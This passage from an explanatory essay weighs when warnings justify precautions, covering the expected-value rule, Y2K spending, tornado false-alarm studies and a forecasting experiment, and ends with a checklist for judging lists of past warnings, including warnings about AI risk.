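Suppose a team completed the study and found that only 6 per cent of warnings of some kind come true, as in the earlier example of 1,000 hazards. Officials could still have good reason to act on them. As in the drawbridge experiment, a precaution is worthwhile on average if

probability of harm × loss prevented > cost of the precaution.

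If a disaster would cost $100 million and a precaution would prevent all of it, a 6 per cent chance justifies spending up to $6 million. If the precaution would prevent only half of the loss, the limit is $3 million. The warning is probably wrong in both cases, but the precaution is still worth taking if it costs less than the limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this reasoning, since they say that a 10 per cent chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously make AI a top priority, but they dispute the estimate. The rule is hard to apply to extinction, though, because the loss is so large that even a tiny probability, including an invented one, appears to justify any precaution. Precautions can also create dangers and may delay benefits such as new medicines, and these effects count against them. The larger the claimed loss, the more the decision depends on whether there is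 good evidence for the probability.

The rule also applies to each part of a precaution separately. The whole Y2K programme may have been worth its price even if the last third of the money was wasted. Quiggin proposed repairing critical systems and waiting for the others to fail, so that spending would stop at the right point. He thinks officials kept spending because their incentives were lopsided. Anyone who argued for waiting would have gained little from being right and could have been sued if a system failed, while anyone who argued for repairs could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong.

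Officials who follow the rule will cause many false alarms, and the total cost can be large. In the example of 1,000 hazards, people gave 313 warnings and 19 came true. If each precaution costs $4 million and each disaster costs $100 million, acting on every warning costs $1,252 million and prevents $1,900 million of damage. But this assumes people keep cooperating after 294 false alarms. If people stopped listening and the same spending prevented less than 66 per cent of the damage, the policy would lose money.

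### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

In Carnation, Washington, a dam siren has gone off by mistake many times. A resident named Becker told Nautilus that if it sounded again she would probably wait to find out whether the danger was real, although she thought waiting was "probably not the right decision". This is the cry-wolf effect, and researchers have mostly studied it with tornado warnings.

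Earlier work on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes mostly found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings. But when Trainor and colleagues surveyed people within a month of a real tornado warning, those in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The published coefficients appear to imply that an increase of ten percentage points in the ratio went with about 18 per cent lower odds of acting. According to Lim and colleagues, a 2009 study by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes also killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for the strength of the tornado and the length of advance warning.

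It is not clear how false alarms would have had this effect, because people hardly seemed to notice them. Almost two-thirds of the people Trainor and colleagues surveyed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Their ratings did not predict whether they took shelter. Places with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects how people respond.

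Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern states in 2016 and found no cry-wolf effect. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had protected themselves. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to have acted. The online survey asked about past behaviour, which people may remember badly, whereas Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent event. But Lim and colleagues had a much larger sample, which makes their result hard to dismiss.

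An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of where people live. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, recruited 2,000 people in Britain for a game with ten seasons. In each season, players had 500 points, worth £5. They saw a forecast of the chance of extreme weather and then stated how much they would pay for protection. The researchers randomly assigned players to receive either accurate forecasts or forecasts that produced many false alarms. About 72 per cent of warnings were expected to come true in the first group and about 43 per cent in the second.

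In the last season, everyone received accurate forecasts. Among players who saw a warning, those with a history of false alarms offered 305 points on average, and those with an accurate history offered 330. The difference is about 8 per cent, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect lasted, since false alarms in the first three seasons reduced payments about as much as those in the three seasons before the last. Players who had experienced many missed alarms offered 349 points, more than those with an accurate history.

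These results suggest that false alarms reduce trust somewhat, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. An 8 per cent drop in response would not reverse the result of the calculation for the 313 warnings, though a much larger drop would. However, the players risked only a few pounds, and the drop could be larger for people who have to leave home or close a factory. Warnings about AI also differ from tornado warnings and those in the game because they come from many people and concern an event that nobody has experienced. An audience may hold one person's failed prediction against everyone who gives a similar warning.

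In the experiment, the stated probability of extreme weather affected payments much more than the history of false alarms did. People who give warnings may therefore lose less by stating a 10 per cent chance than by announcing that disaster is coming. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that openness can reduce scepticism, though it cites evidence that people take fewer precautions over time against hazards with many false alarms.

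### Questions to ask about any list of past warnings

- How did the compiler find the cases, and did the compiler already know how they ended?
- How many other warnings could the compiler have chosen?
- What harm, size and date did the original document give?
- If the harm did not occur, what is the evidence about what would have happened without precautions?
- Which of the warnings are still unresolved?
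- How many of the cases are independent, and how wide is the interval around the result?
- Would another reasonable reference class give a different answer?
- What would it cost to act on the new warning, and what would it cost to ignore it if it is true?
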